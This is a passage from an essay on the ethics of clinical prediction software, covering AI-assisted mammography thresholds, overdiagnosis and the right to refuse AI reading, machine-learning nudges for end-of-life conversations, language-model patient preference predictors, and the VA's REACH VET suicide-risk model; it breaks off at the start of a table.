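The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. Suppose Karin thinks a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. Eva thinks it is 19 times as bad, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If both have a 3% chance of cancer, Karin should have more tests and Eva should not. If we count the harm of a false alarm as 1, recall has an expected benefit for Karin of 0.03 × 49 = 1.47 and an expected harm of 0.97. For Eva, the expected benefit is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57, and the expected harm is the same.

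The 2,385 women in MASAI who scored 10 without a flag had, on average, this same 3% chance of cancer, but Karin's 2% threshold would not justify recalling all of them. After looking at the images, the radiologists recalled 227 of these women, of whom 72 had cancer. For most of those not recalled, the chance of cancer after a radiologist had looked was presumably far below 3%. A woman's threshold should apply to that later estimate, which uses both the software and the radiologist's judgment. Radiologists currently answer only yes or no, so they would have to estimate the chance of cancer as a number before anyone could apply Karin's threshold.

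### Letting patients set it

The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argued in Nature Medicine that thresholds should follow the patient's values. When software turns a probability into "recall" or "don't recall" at a fixed cut-off, that cut-off reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, and they think the developer should not make that judgement for every patient. They favour two alternatives, both involving a clinician. The software can show the probability and let the clinician and patient set the threshold, or it can calculate a recommendation from the patient's own attitudes to risk.

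They suggest learning those attitudes through a short questionnaire before the scan, like the ones financial advisers give investors. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), the institute's account of the proposal, gives an example question: whether a patient would rather risk complications from treating a benign tumour than miss a malignant one. When Creel and her colleagues surveyed American patient-advocacy groups, most respondents wanted a human reader involved and disliked the idea of someone managing uncertainty about their scan without considering their preferences.

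The argument seems right about who bears the consequences, since Karin and Eva will live with the biopsy or the missed cancer. Neither is mistaken about the facts, but their preferences are harder to turn into a number. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who is averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90%. By the formula, such a patient considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed cancer. That threshold might suit a decision about dangerous surgery, but in MASAI even the women flagged as extra high risk had only about a 28% chance of cancer, so it would probably send most of them home without more tests. It therefore seems better to ask patients how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed cancer than to ask them directly for a percentage.

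Even then, the answer may depend on the wording. A doctor could truthfully tell Eva that she has a 97% chance of not having cancer, or that her risk is about five times the average for women at screening. The second statement could easily frighten her into choosing Karin's threshold. Many people also struggle to tell a risk of 3% from one of 0.3%, though the difference decides whether either woman should have more tests. Creel and her co-authors accept that framing can distort the answers. They want researchers to test the questionnaires, and they would keep a default threshold for patients who have no preference or don't want to give one. Framing can also influence experts who set a common threshold, but they have time to look at the question from several sides, which a woman filling in a form before a scan may not have.

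Screening programmes also have reasons to want one rule for all women. They monitor recall rates to catch radiologists who miss too much, which is harder if each woman has her own threshold. If two women have identical images and only one gets a biopsy, the other may later turn out to have cancer and say she misunderstood the questionnaire. That risk is a good reason to set the default carefully and keep a clear record of what each woman chose. It is a weaker reason to deny women any choice, because they can already decline screening altogether, which departs much further from the standard rule.

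Capacity is a more serious problem. If the radiologists had recalled every unflagged woman who scored 10, they would have added 2,158 recalls to the group's 861. The follow-up clinics would have needed about three and a half times as many appointments, and women with obvious tumours could have waited longer for theirs. Karin's low threshold could therefore affect other women's care, whereas Eva, with her high threshold, frees an appointment when she declines one. If a programme wants to try patient-set thresholds, it could start by letting women choose fewer tests than the default, and set a limit on how many more they can ask for.

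The more common request may well be for more tests. Women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* preferred AI to be sensitive in detecting possible cancer, even if this caused more needless worry. Interviews can't show how widespread that preference is. But if most women share it, lowering the threshold for everyone would give them most of what they want without a questionnaire, though the programme would need to pay for the extra clinics. The women in an Australian study, *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, expected to have a say in such decisions.

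### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The formula so far counts every cancer found as a benefit, but some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. Unlike a false alarm, it involves a real cancer, so the woman may have surgery, radiation or drugs she doesn't need. Doctors usually can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, and a woman whose treatment was unnecessary may believe that screening saved her life.

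Overdiagnosis raises the threshold. If a share *q* of the cancers found are overdiagnosed and needless treatment does harm *D*, the benefit of finding a cancer falls from *B* to (1 − *q*)*B* − *qD*. If Karin thinks needless treatment is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and *q* is 10%, the benefit falls from 49 to 42.1 and her threshold rises only from 2% to 2.3%. If *q* is 30%, the benefit is 28.3 and her threshold is 3.4%, so she should no longer want more tests at a 3% risk. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that Karin can't work out her threshold without an estimate of overdiagnosis, which many patients have never heard of.

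The evidence from MASAI is mixed on how many of the extra cancers were of this kind. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest-grade ductal type, the one most likely to be harmless, and about half was in the highest grade. Hernström and colleagues find this reassuring. Radiologists in the AI group also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

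In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel sees the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This conclusion seems premature, because many overdiagnosed invasive cancers would also be small and confined to the breast.

The interval cancers give another reason for caution. The rates Gommers and colleagues report imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11, although radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the difference should have been much larger. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening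 or later, or never, and the trial can't yet show how many would never have been found. Later screening rounds should help to show this, because if AI is finding cancers earlier, those rounds should find fewer.

Sensitivity in the trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but the difference does not settle this either. The trial's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Detecting another 50 harmless cancers beyond the 262 found without AI would raise it from 73.8% to 77.0% without helping anyone.

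### Refusing an AI reading

Some women may object to the software itself, whatever threshold it uses. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to insist that doctors alone make the diagnosis and plan treatment. Part of their case is that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that doctors help patients work out what they want. They also see refusal as a political right. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they describe refusal as a way for citizens to act on concerns about AI's role in society, provided those concerns are rational and others could accept them as public reasons.

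A critic who also supports the right objects to that last condition, because hospitals would have to judge whether a patient's ideology or religion was reasonable. Respect for autonomy gives a simpler basis, since competent patients can refuse a blood transfusion without having their reasons judged. But patients who refuse a transfusion are keeping something out of their bodies, whereas those who refuse AI are telling the hospital how to examine an image it already has. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* makes a similar distinction for Britain, where patients can refuse a treatment because they distrust AI, but it is less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI on their tissue samples. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, European law does not explicitly recognise a right to avoid automated medical decisions either.

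Screening trials have let women refuse AI. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent for the MASAI trial, and women learned about it from their invitation letters and text messages. Anyone who objected could say so at the appointment and have two radiologists read her images without AI. Only 172 of 106,106 women did. Britain's EDITH trial has a similar arrangement. It will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. The University of Warwick (2026) warns in its leaflet for participants that if a woman opts out after her appointment, AI may already have read her images.

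The true level of reluctance about AI is probably well above the 0.2% opt-out rate, because women who missed the notice or didn't want to make a fuss would also have stayed in. In a survey of 924 patients at American breast imaging clinics, 74% accepted AI as the only reader or as a second one, according to HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation*, though that survey asked a different question in a different country.

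The usual argument against a right to refuse AI is that it burdens other patients too much. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which is about language models, argues that a claim to refuse is less compelling when it requires a hospital to keep parallel staff or systems. For mammograms the burden is still small. Each woman who opts out needs about one extra reading, which takes a radiologist a little over a minute. If a quarter of women opted out, AI would reduce readings by about 33% instead of 44%. Opting out would not clearly harm these women either, since the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A woman who worries more about overdiagnosis than about a missed cancer could reasonably prefer two human readers.

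This could change if programmes come to rely on AI and employ fewer radiologists. Respondents to a British pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked whether patients could still refuse once human readers had lost the skill or were no longer available. A right to refuse would then require someone to pay to maintain those skills. Allowing refusal also doesn't excuse a hospital that uses bad software, because consent can't make deficient care acceptable, as Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues.

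Ploug and Holm now think that a right to refuse AI has weaknesses. A patient who refuses can avoid a biased or inaccurate system but can't correct its mistakes, and she loses whatever benefit it offers. As that benefit grows, people will stop refusing. They propose adding a right to an independent second opinion, which could come from another AI. In MASAI, a worried woman with a score of 8 or 9 could have used this right to get a second reader, but only if she knew that just one radiologist had looked at her mammogram. A second AI would be cheaper than a second radiologist. But if its developers had trained it on similar images, it might miss the same cancers, and she would have less reason to be reassured by its agreement than she might think.

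## End-of-life care: predicting death, and predicting what a patient would have wanted

Most people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about what they wanted from treatment. Some receive chemotherapy in their last days that they might have refused if asked, and others lose the ability to answer before anyone asks. One American health system has tested software that estimates which patients may die soon, so that doctors can ask them in time. For people who can no longer speak for themselves, ethicists have proposed software that predicts what they would have said, and researchers have started testing early versions.

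### A text message on the morning of the appointment

Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to twelve months, and they tend to be too optimistic. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested a remedy at nine cancer clinics run by the University of Pennsylvania. Every Thursday, a machine-learning model used health records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians then got an email linking to a list of up to six of their highest-risk patients, all with a risk of at least 10%. It also showed how many "serious illness conversations" they had held in the past four weeks, compared with their colleagues. These conversations are structured talks about what a patient understands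 of the illness and what matters most to them. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having one, unless they had ticked a box to opt out.

In the trial's "stepped-wedge" design, all the clinics started without the prompts, and every four weeks two more of the eight clinic groups began receiving them, in random order, until all had them. Researchers could therefore compare clinics that had the prompts with clinics still waiting. Between June and November 2019 the trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, and conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients. The clinicians had already had training and about a year of weekly emails on their performance, so the prompts raised the rate beyond what that encouragement had achieved.

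*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients.

| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, visits by high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversations, all other visits | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
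| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Entry into hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The rise in conversations was large and lasting, though more than 86% of visits by high-risk patients still did not include one. It is less clear how much the predictions contributed, because conversations also tripled at visits by patients the model had not flagged, and the trial tested the scores, emails and texts only in combination. Ravi Parikh, one of the investigators, says in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of enthusiastic doctors accounted for most of the increase. A later trial of 4,450 patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, prompted patients as well as clinicians and found only a marginal improvement over an active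 control.

The evidence on chemotherapy is weaker. Only 24 patients in the control period received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks of life. After adjusting for clinic and calendar period, Manz and colleagues estimate that the prompts cut the odds by 75%, equivalent to a fall from 10.4% to about 3%. The raw figures show a much smaller fall, and the adjustment had little data to draw on because no control group remained once every clinic had the prompts. Among the patients the model had flagged, the rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and chance could explain the adjusted difference (p = 0.06). The prompts may well have reduced late chemotherapy, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

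### Asking patients or steering them

The best argument for the prompts is that they serve autonomy. A patient who doesn't know she is dying can't decide how to spend the time she has left. When the University of Pennsylvania announced the long-term results, it noted that some patients with incurable cancer may want treatment that extends life as long as possible, while others may have different priorities. Hal and Sal, the two imaginary patients discussed earlier, wanted different things from the same six months, so a good conversation would lead Hal to decline chemotherapy and Sal to accept it.

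The researchers did not ask patients whether their care matched their wishes, so the trial's results can't be used to distinguish patients like Hal from patients like Sal. Manz and colleagues nonetheless describe the fall in late chemotherapy as a reduction in "low-value cancer care". Suppose that ten of every hundred dying patients received late chemotherapy before the prompts and seven did afterwards. The three who went without it may all have been like Hal, or one may have been like Sal, talked out of treatment by a doctor who had just seen her name on a list of people likely to die. The researchers also did not measure patients' distress or quality of life.

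Defenders can fairly reply that before the prompts arrived, patients mostly got whatever treatment their doctors were used to giving, without being asked what they wanted. The small changes in hospital deaths, intensive care and hospice use also count against the idea that doctors were pushing flagged patients to give up, though they will disappoint anyone who hoped that more conversations would transform the end of life. According to Penn LDI's *Machine Learning Nudges Show Promise in Improving End of Life Care*, an account from the university's health economics institute, the investigators accept that an algorithm should not define what an individual patient counts as a good outcome. The model predicts only death, so it doesn't define this, but the investigators came closer to doing so when they counted less chemotherapy as an improvement.

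The 10% cut-off also involves a value judgment. Prompting at a 10% risk implies, by the formula for a screening threshold, that a missed conversation is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one. That seems reasonable if the conversation is open-ended, because most people lose little by being asked what they want. An earlier randomised trial also found that a guide for such conversations eased anxiety and depression. But the cut-off would be much too low if the conversation usually led to less treatment. About 65% of the patients the model flagged were still alive at the end of follow-up.

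Patients may never learn that a score prompted the conversation. The university's review board waived informed consent because it judged the risk minimal, and the published procedure includes no step for telling patients about the score. Patients could not opt out of being scored, although clinicians could opt out of a reminder about a particular patient. A patient can at least ask her doctor to explain a hunch, which weakens the defence that doctors have always acted on private hunches about who is dying. Parikh says that clinicians need to know why the algorithm makes a prediction before they will trust it. Telling a patient at the start of an appointment that the computer flagged her would be cruel, and misleading if she has an 88% chance of surviving the next six months. It would be kinder to tell all new patients that the clinic uses software to remind doctors about these conversations,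 and to ask whether they want to have them.

The lack of disclosure is more worrying because some organizations could gain financially from the prompts. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, 2024) examined the costs of 1,187 high-risk patients in the trial who had died by December 2020. Spending in the last six months of life was about $75 a day lower with the prompts, or $13,747 per patient, and roughly $13 million in total. Most of the difference came from cancer drugs. A hospital that earns money from each infusion would lose income, so the temptation to use the prompts to save money is greatest for insurers and for hospitals that keep a share of the savings. Manz and colleagues recommend such tools to practices with performance-based payment.

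Savings aren't evidence of wrongdoing, because unwanted chemotherapy is expensive as well as unpleasant. But they do give an institution a reason not to look too closely at whether the patients who stopped treatment wanted to stop. At visits by people on Medicaid, conversations rose from 0.9% to 5.2%, a larger relative increase than for other patients, and Manz and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have offset doctors' biases about whom to talk to. This makes care fairer if the conversations are open, but if they steer people away from treatment, they affect these poorer patients most.

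The tools may also move from predicting the risk of death to recommending whether to give a particular treatment, a development expected in an interview about the spending study in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. Such a tool would need a goal, as Watson for Oncology did, so the choice of goal could no longer be left to the conversation.

### Deciding for someone who can't answer

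*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

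In many countries, the family of a patient who can't decide for herself should aim for "substituted judgment", which means choosing what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question (what the patient would have decided in these circumstances) and a moral claim (that others should act on the answer). Software could help only with the factual question. Acting for someone who can't decide is at most soft paternalism, and substituted judgment is meant to avoid even that by putting the patient's values ahead of other people's views of what is good for her.

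Relatives often misjudge what a patient would have wanted. Researchers test them by asking a competent person what they would want in an imagined emergency and asking a relative to guess the answer. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that relatives guessed wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues call this sort of performance only slightly better than chance, which is a little harsh, since a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Still, a one-in-three error rate is alarming when the decision is whether to keep someone alive. A study described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) suggests that relatives' own values and assumptions about life with dementia may also influence what they recommend.

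The idea of a statistical predictor dates from 2007, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, but the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler gave it its standard form in 2014. They proposed a large survey in which people would give details such as their age, religion, education, attitudes and experience of illness, and say which treatments they would want in various situations. A model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes. When someone like S could no longer decide, a doctor would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want tube feeding.

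If most young women with her background would refuse it, the model would predict that S would too. Critics objected that this gives her family information about other women rather than about S. Earp and colleagues, now including Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version called the P4. Their proposal is roughly that S, while she is well, gives permission to use some of her emails, social media posts, medical records or recorded consultations. She might also answer a questionnaire about treatment choices. Engineers then fine-tune an LLM on this material, training it a little further so that its output reflects her words. They can give the questionnaire more weight than her shopping history by training on it more times. If S loses capacity, her doctors describe the situation to the model, which predicts what treatment she would want, how much say she would want her family to have,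 and how sure she would be. Her family and doctors treat the prediction as evidence and make the decision themselves.

Language models can sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence, so Earp and colleagues want the P4 to show how uncertain each prediction is. If S had often written that life has value in any condition, the P4 might predict that she would want the feeding to continue, even though most women like her would not.

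### What the tests show so far

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted that the P4 could work, but later helped build the first predictor to use machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more detail about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted these wishes more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

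This is an encouraging result for such a simple method, but a single accuracy figure can be misleading. If 65% of a population wanted resuscitation, a rule that predicted "yes" for everybody would be 65% accurate without using any information about individual patients. Accuracy also gives the two possible mistakes equal weight. Many people would think it far worse to let someone die who wanted to live than to resuscitate someone who didn't want it, and others would think the opposite.

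The evidence for language models is thinner. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each faced 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost to the patient. In two of the four experiments, GPT-4 predicted the answers to 20 unseen questions. Real patients may be less consistent than synthetic ones, so even a high score here would be weak evidence that the model can predict what they want. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well language models could predict individuals' decisions about allocating kidneys. Showing the models 20 of a person's earlier decisions brought little or no improvement, while a small conventional neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached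 82%. People's views on who should get a kidney aren't the same as their wishes for their own care, and the P4 would use fine-tuning instead of examples in a prompt. Still, the comparison suggests that a few direct questions and a simple statistical model could do better than a complex "digital twin".

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, put more hope in a study in which language models used long interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a social survey. They say 85% accuracy of this kind would be much better than most relatives manage. But the study's 85% is the models' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the models would have matched 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of their answers, which is about as well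 as relatives do.

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a full P4. The version described on the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page would use a person's choices in structured scenarios to learn how priorities such as longevity, comfort and independence shift with circumstances. Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, is planning tests with patient data. As Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* explains, he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. This would skew the results, because people who have recovered are probably happier with their treatment than those who died or never woke up would have been. He aims to be right about two-thirds of the time, about as often as relatives are.

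### Would a correct prediction be enough?

Some critics would object even to a predictor that was never wrong. Annoni, whose article set off a debate in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that autonomy is more than having your preferences satisfied. The doctor who says "trust me" and happens to pick the right treatment still takes the choice away from a patient who can speak. The objection has less force for S, who can't make the choice herself and so doesn't lose it to a prediction. Her husband's opinion is also a prediction. The objection is better understood as a reason to involve people earlier. Some of the P4's commentators suggest using it to draft an advance directive, a written statement of wishes, which the person could correct and sign while still competent. The signed document would express that person's choice, even if software had suggested the wording.

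*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict, and argues that this limits relatives and advance directives just as much as software. That is right, but it also means that no predictor is likely to get close to 100% accuracy, and that a post S wrote at 19 may be a poor guide to her views at 26.

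A harder question is which wishes to predict. Imagine a patient who would have refused an intravenous drug only because he was terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues (2026) say the P4 should base its prediction on his deeper values rather than such fears, so it should favour the drug. Many relatives would agree. But someone then has to decide which of his preferences are fears and which are values, and a doctor who thinks refusing treatment is irrational could attribute almost any refusal to fear. The tests so far don't address this problem, and because they score a predictor by whether it matches what people say they would choose, a P4 that corrected for the fear of needles would score lower.

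Personalising a model doesn't remove the worry about using other people's data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those records might predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation because other patients distrusted hospitals. Fine-tuning the model on her own words should help, but Starke and Jox warned that an LLM could still reproduce the views most common in its original training text. Her family couldn't easily tell when that had happened.

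*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents this point as a dilemma. If S wrote something relevant, her family can read it for themselves, and if she didn't, the model has little to go on. But finding one message among twenty years of email is harder than this argument implies. Earp and colleagues give the example of a man who once wrote to a friend whose father could not communicate after a stroke. The man said he would never want to be kept alive like that. A program that found this email would be very useful, because his family could read it and judge whether he meant it and whether his own condition was similar. They can't do that with a bare prediction. Such a search tool also seems much easier to test and trust than a simulated patient.

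Families might also find it psychologically hard to go against a direct, numerical prediction. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) raise this worry in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, using the example of a woman on a ventilator whose children must decide about dialysis and are trying to recall anything she said that might guide them. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the tool unless the patient had asked for it, and that some would be relieved not to carry the whole responsibility. They cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know their wishes. But hearing about relatives' mistakes just before answering probably lowered that figure, and nobody told the patients how often a predictor would be wrong.

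For S, the families' objection is weaker than usual because her relatives already disagree. A prediction with a 70% chance of being right could give her husband and parents a reason to look again at what she said and wrote. But one side could also use it against the other, and the other side would have good reason not to give in, since the prediction has a 30% chance of being wrong.

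## Suicide-risk prediction: when a tool prompts help that was not asked for

The software at the Pennsylvania cancer clinics prompted doctors to raise a subject with patients who were coming in anyway. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, goes further by using software to choose patients for staff to contact about their risk of suicide, whether or not they have asked for help. Staff can't tell beforehand whether a call will reach someone in crisis or intrude on someone who was never going to harm themselves.

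### From a health record to a phone call

The VA launched its programme, REACH VET, in 2017. Each month a statistical model scores everyone who has had VA health care in the past two years. The original version used 61 inputs from patients' records, including earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression, recent emergency visits, medicines and marital status. Staff at each medical facility then receive the names of the 0.1% of its patients with the highest scores, more than 6,000 people nationally.

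GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by congressional auditors, sets out the steps required after a veteran is flagged. A coordinator assigns each veteran to a clinician, who checks the record for gaps in care such as missed appointments. The clinician must then contact the veteran, explain that their statistical risk is raised and discuss extra care. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), these conversations are unscripted, and the veteran can decline anything the clinician offers. REACH VET is more open than the Pennsylvania trial because clinicians tell veterans about the flag.

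The tool flags a fixed share of each facility's patients rather than everyone above a set level of risk. This keeps the workload predictable (the seven facilities GAO looked at had between 16 and 46 flagged patients each in June 2021), but two veterans with the same score can get different treatment if one attends a hospital whose other patients are at higher risk.

The model also ranks people by risk rather than by how much a call would help them, so in the terms of the intensive care example, it follows need rather than benefit. About 76% of the veterans it flagged up to June 2021 had no earlier high-risk warning from staff on their records. But officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of these people as patients, and the VA's internal evaluations suggested that many were already getting its most intensive mental health care. One official thought the model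 was most helpful for newly diagnosed cancer patients, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health services. The VA has proposed combining the score with signs that a veteran is dropping out of treatment, which would make the ranking better reflect who would benefit.

### What the calls changed

The model flags veterans when they are doing badly, and many would have improved anyway, so comparing them before and after a flag would make almost any programme look good. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* by making three comparisons, using the records of 173,313 people.

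The share of flagged veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after. Among veterans just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points, or 6 points less. McCarthy and colleagues then ran the same model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and found that the fall was already 4 points larger among veterans above the cut-off. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of REACH VET, which rises to 5 points after adjustment for age and sex.

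| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect, adjusted for age and sex |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per person |
| Scheduled appointments missed | 1 percentage point fewer |
| Psychiatric hospital admissions | 0.08 fewer per person |
| Veterans with a new safety plan, among those without a recent one | 8 percentage points more |
| Veterans with a documented suicide attempt | 5 percentage points fewer |
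| Deaths by suicide | No detectable difference |

The results for appointments are the most trustworthy, though the effects are small. The method assumes that the difference between the groups would have stayed the same without the programme, but for attempts, the groups' trends already differed slightly before anyone was flagged. Adjusting for age and sex also more than doubles the estimate, which is odd because the groups were so similar in both. But clinicians who watch flagged veterans more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. REACH VET probably did reduce attempts, but it would be unwise to rely on the figure of 5 points.

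Deaths are harder to study because they are much rarer. During the programme, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide within six months (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 similar veterans before it began (0.25%). McCarthy and colleagues calculate that they would have needed nearly three times as much data to detect a 10% reduction. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect. Their two-year estimate is compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more.

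Neither study shows that the programme saves veterans' lives, although a former head of the VA told Government Executive that research had shown this. The programme may be saving some lives, but nobody has yet been able to detect a reduction in deaths.

### Divorced and male

In May 2024 an investigation by the Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, found that the VA's model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reports that the model also left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in fifty men disclose to the VA. The suicide rate among women veterans had just risen 24% in a year. The VA's head of suicide prevention replied that the developers had considered sexual trauma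 but found it was not among the strongest predictors, whereas being male was.

Both sides may be right about the facts. Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so a model built to predict deaths will mostly flag men. Women made up only 7% of the veterans flagged in 2017 and 2018.

However, a model with no input for a particular group may still flag its members through other inputs. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, found that veterans recently involved with the criminal justice system made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of those flagged, although the model had no input for this involvement. A better test of fairness would take the patients who later attempted suicide or died and compare the share of women the model had flagged with the share of men. The VA declined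 to give data on flagged veterans to the Fuller Project.

If women did worse on that test, the VA could reserve places on the list for them. Some of those women would have lower scores than the men they displaced, so the list might include fewer of the people who go on to die. Someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for equity, as with the race term in the kidney equation.

The VA instead changed the model. Version 2.0, in use since June 2025, adds sexual trauma and partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). It has 650 predictors, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. These results suggest a better ranking, but the studies by McCarthy,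 Dent and their colleagues cover only the old version, so they can't show whether calls prompted by the new one do more good. With so many predictors, clinicians will also find it harder to explain to veterans why the model flagged them.

In 2026 the VA reported that the suicide rate had fallen among veterans enrolled in its health care and risen among those who were not (KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026)). Enrolled veterans get many other kinds of help and may differ from the rest in other ways, so the difference can't be attributed to REACH VET. The programme also can't reach veterans outside the system. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) reports that around 60% of veterans who die by suicide have had no VA health care in the previous two years.

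### Wrong for 990 people in 1,000

Even a good model will mostly flag people who would not have died by suicide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 patients die by suicide in a year. A model flags the 1,000 patients it scores as highest risk, and 10 of the 100 are among them. The flagged group's risk is 1%, about eleven times that of everyone else. Yet 990 of the 1,000 would not have died by suicide that year, and the model missed 90 of the 100 deaths. Even if the model had flagged all 100, the other 900 people on a list of that length would not have died by suicide.

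Harris and colleagues applied REACH VET's original model to records from five months of 2018. It flagged about 6,276 people a month, of whom an average of 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. About 98% of suicides were among people it had not flagged. The model did better when they counted attempts as well as deaths, with 5.2% of flagged veterans attempting suicide or dying by it within the month. The programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some deaths, which would make the model look less accurate than it was, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was minimal.

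Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped refine the original model, told Government Executive that the VA could use the same money to reach three times as many people who go on to die by suicide if it applied a different model to recently hospitalized patients.

A flagged veteran who would not have died may still be depressed and glad that someone rang, so it seems too harsh to call every such flag a false alarm. A fairer measure is how many people receive a response for each death it prevents. If calls prevented one in five of the deaths in the invented group, staff would make 1,000 calls to prevent two deaths, or 500 calls for each. Most people would think that well worth doing, but very few would accept locking 500 people in a ward for the same result.

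### How much a flag can justify

Responses to a possible suicide risk differ in how far they override the person's wishes. The table gives a standard that seems reasonable for each, assuming the person is an adult who has not agreed to the response in advance.

| Response | What it overrides | Evidence it should need | Doubt about capacity it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
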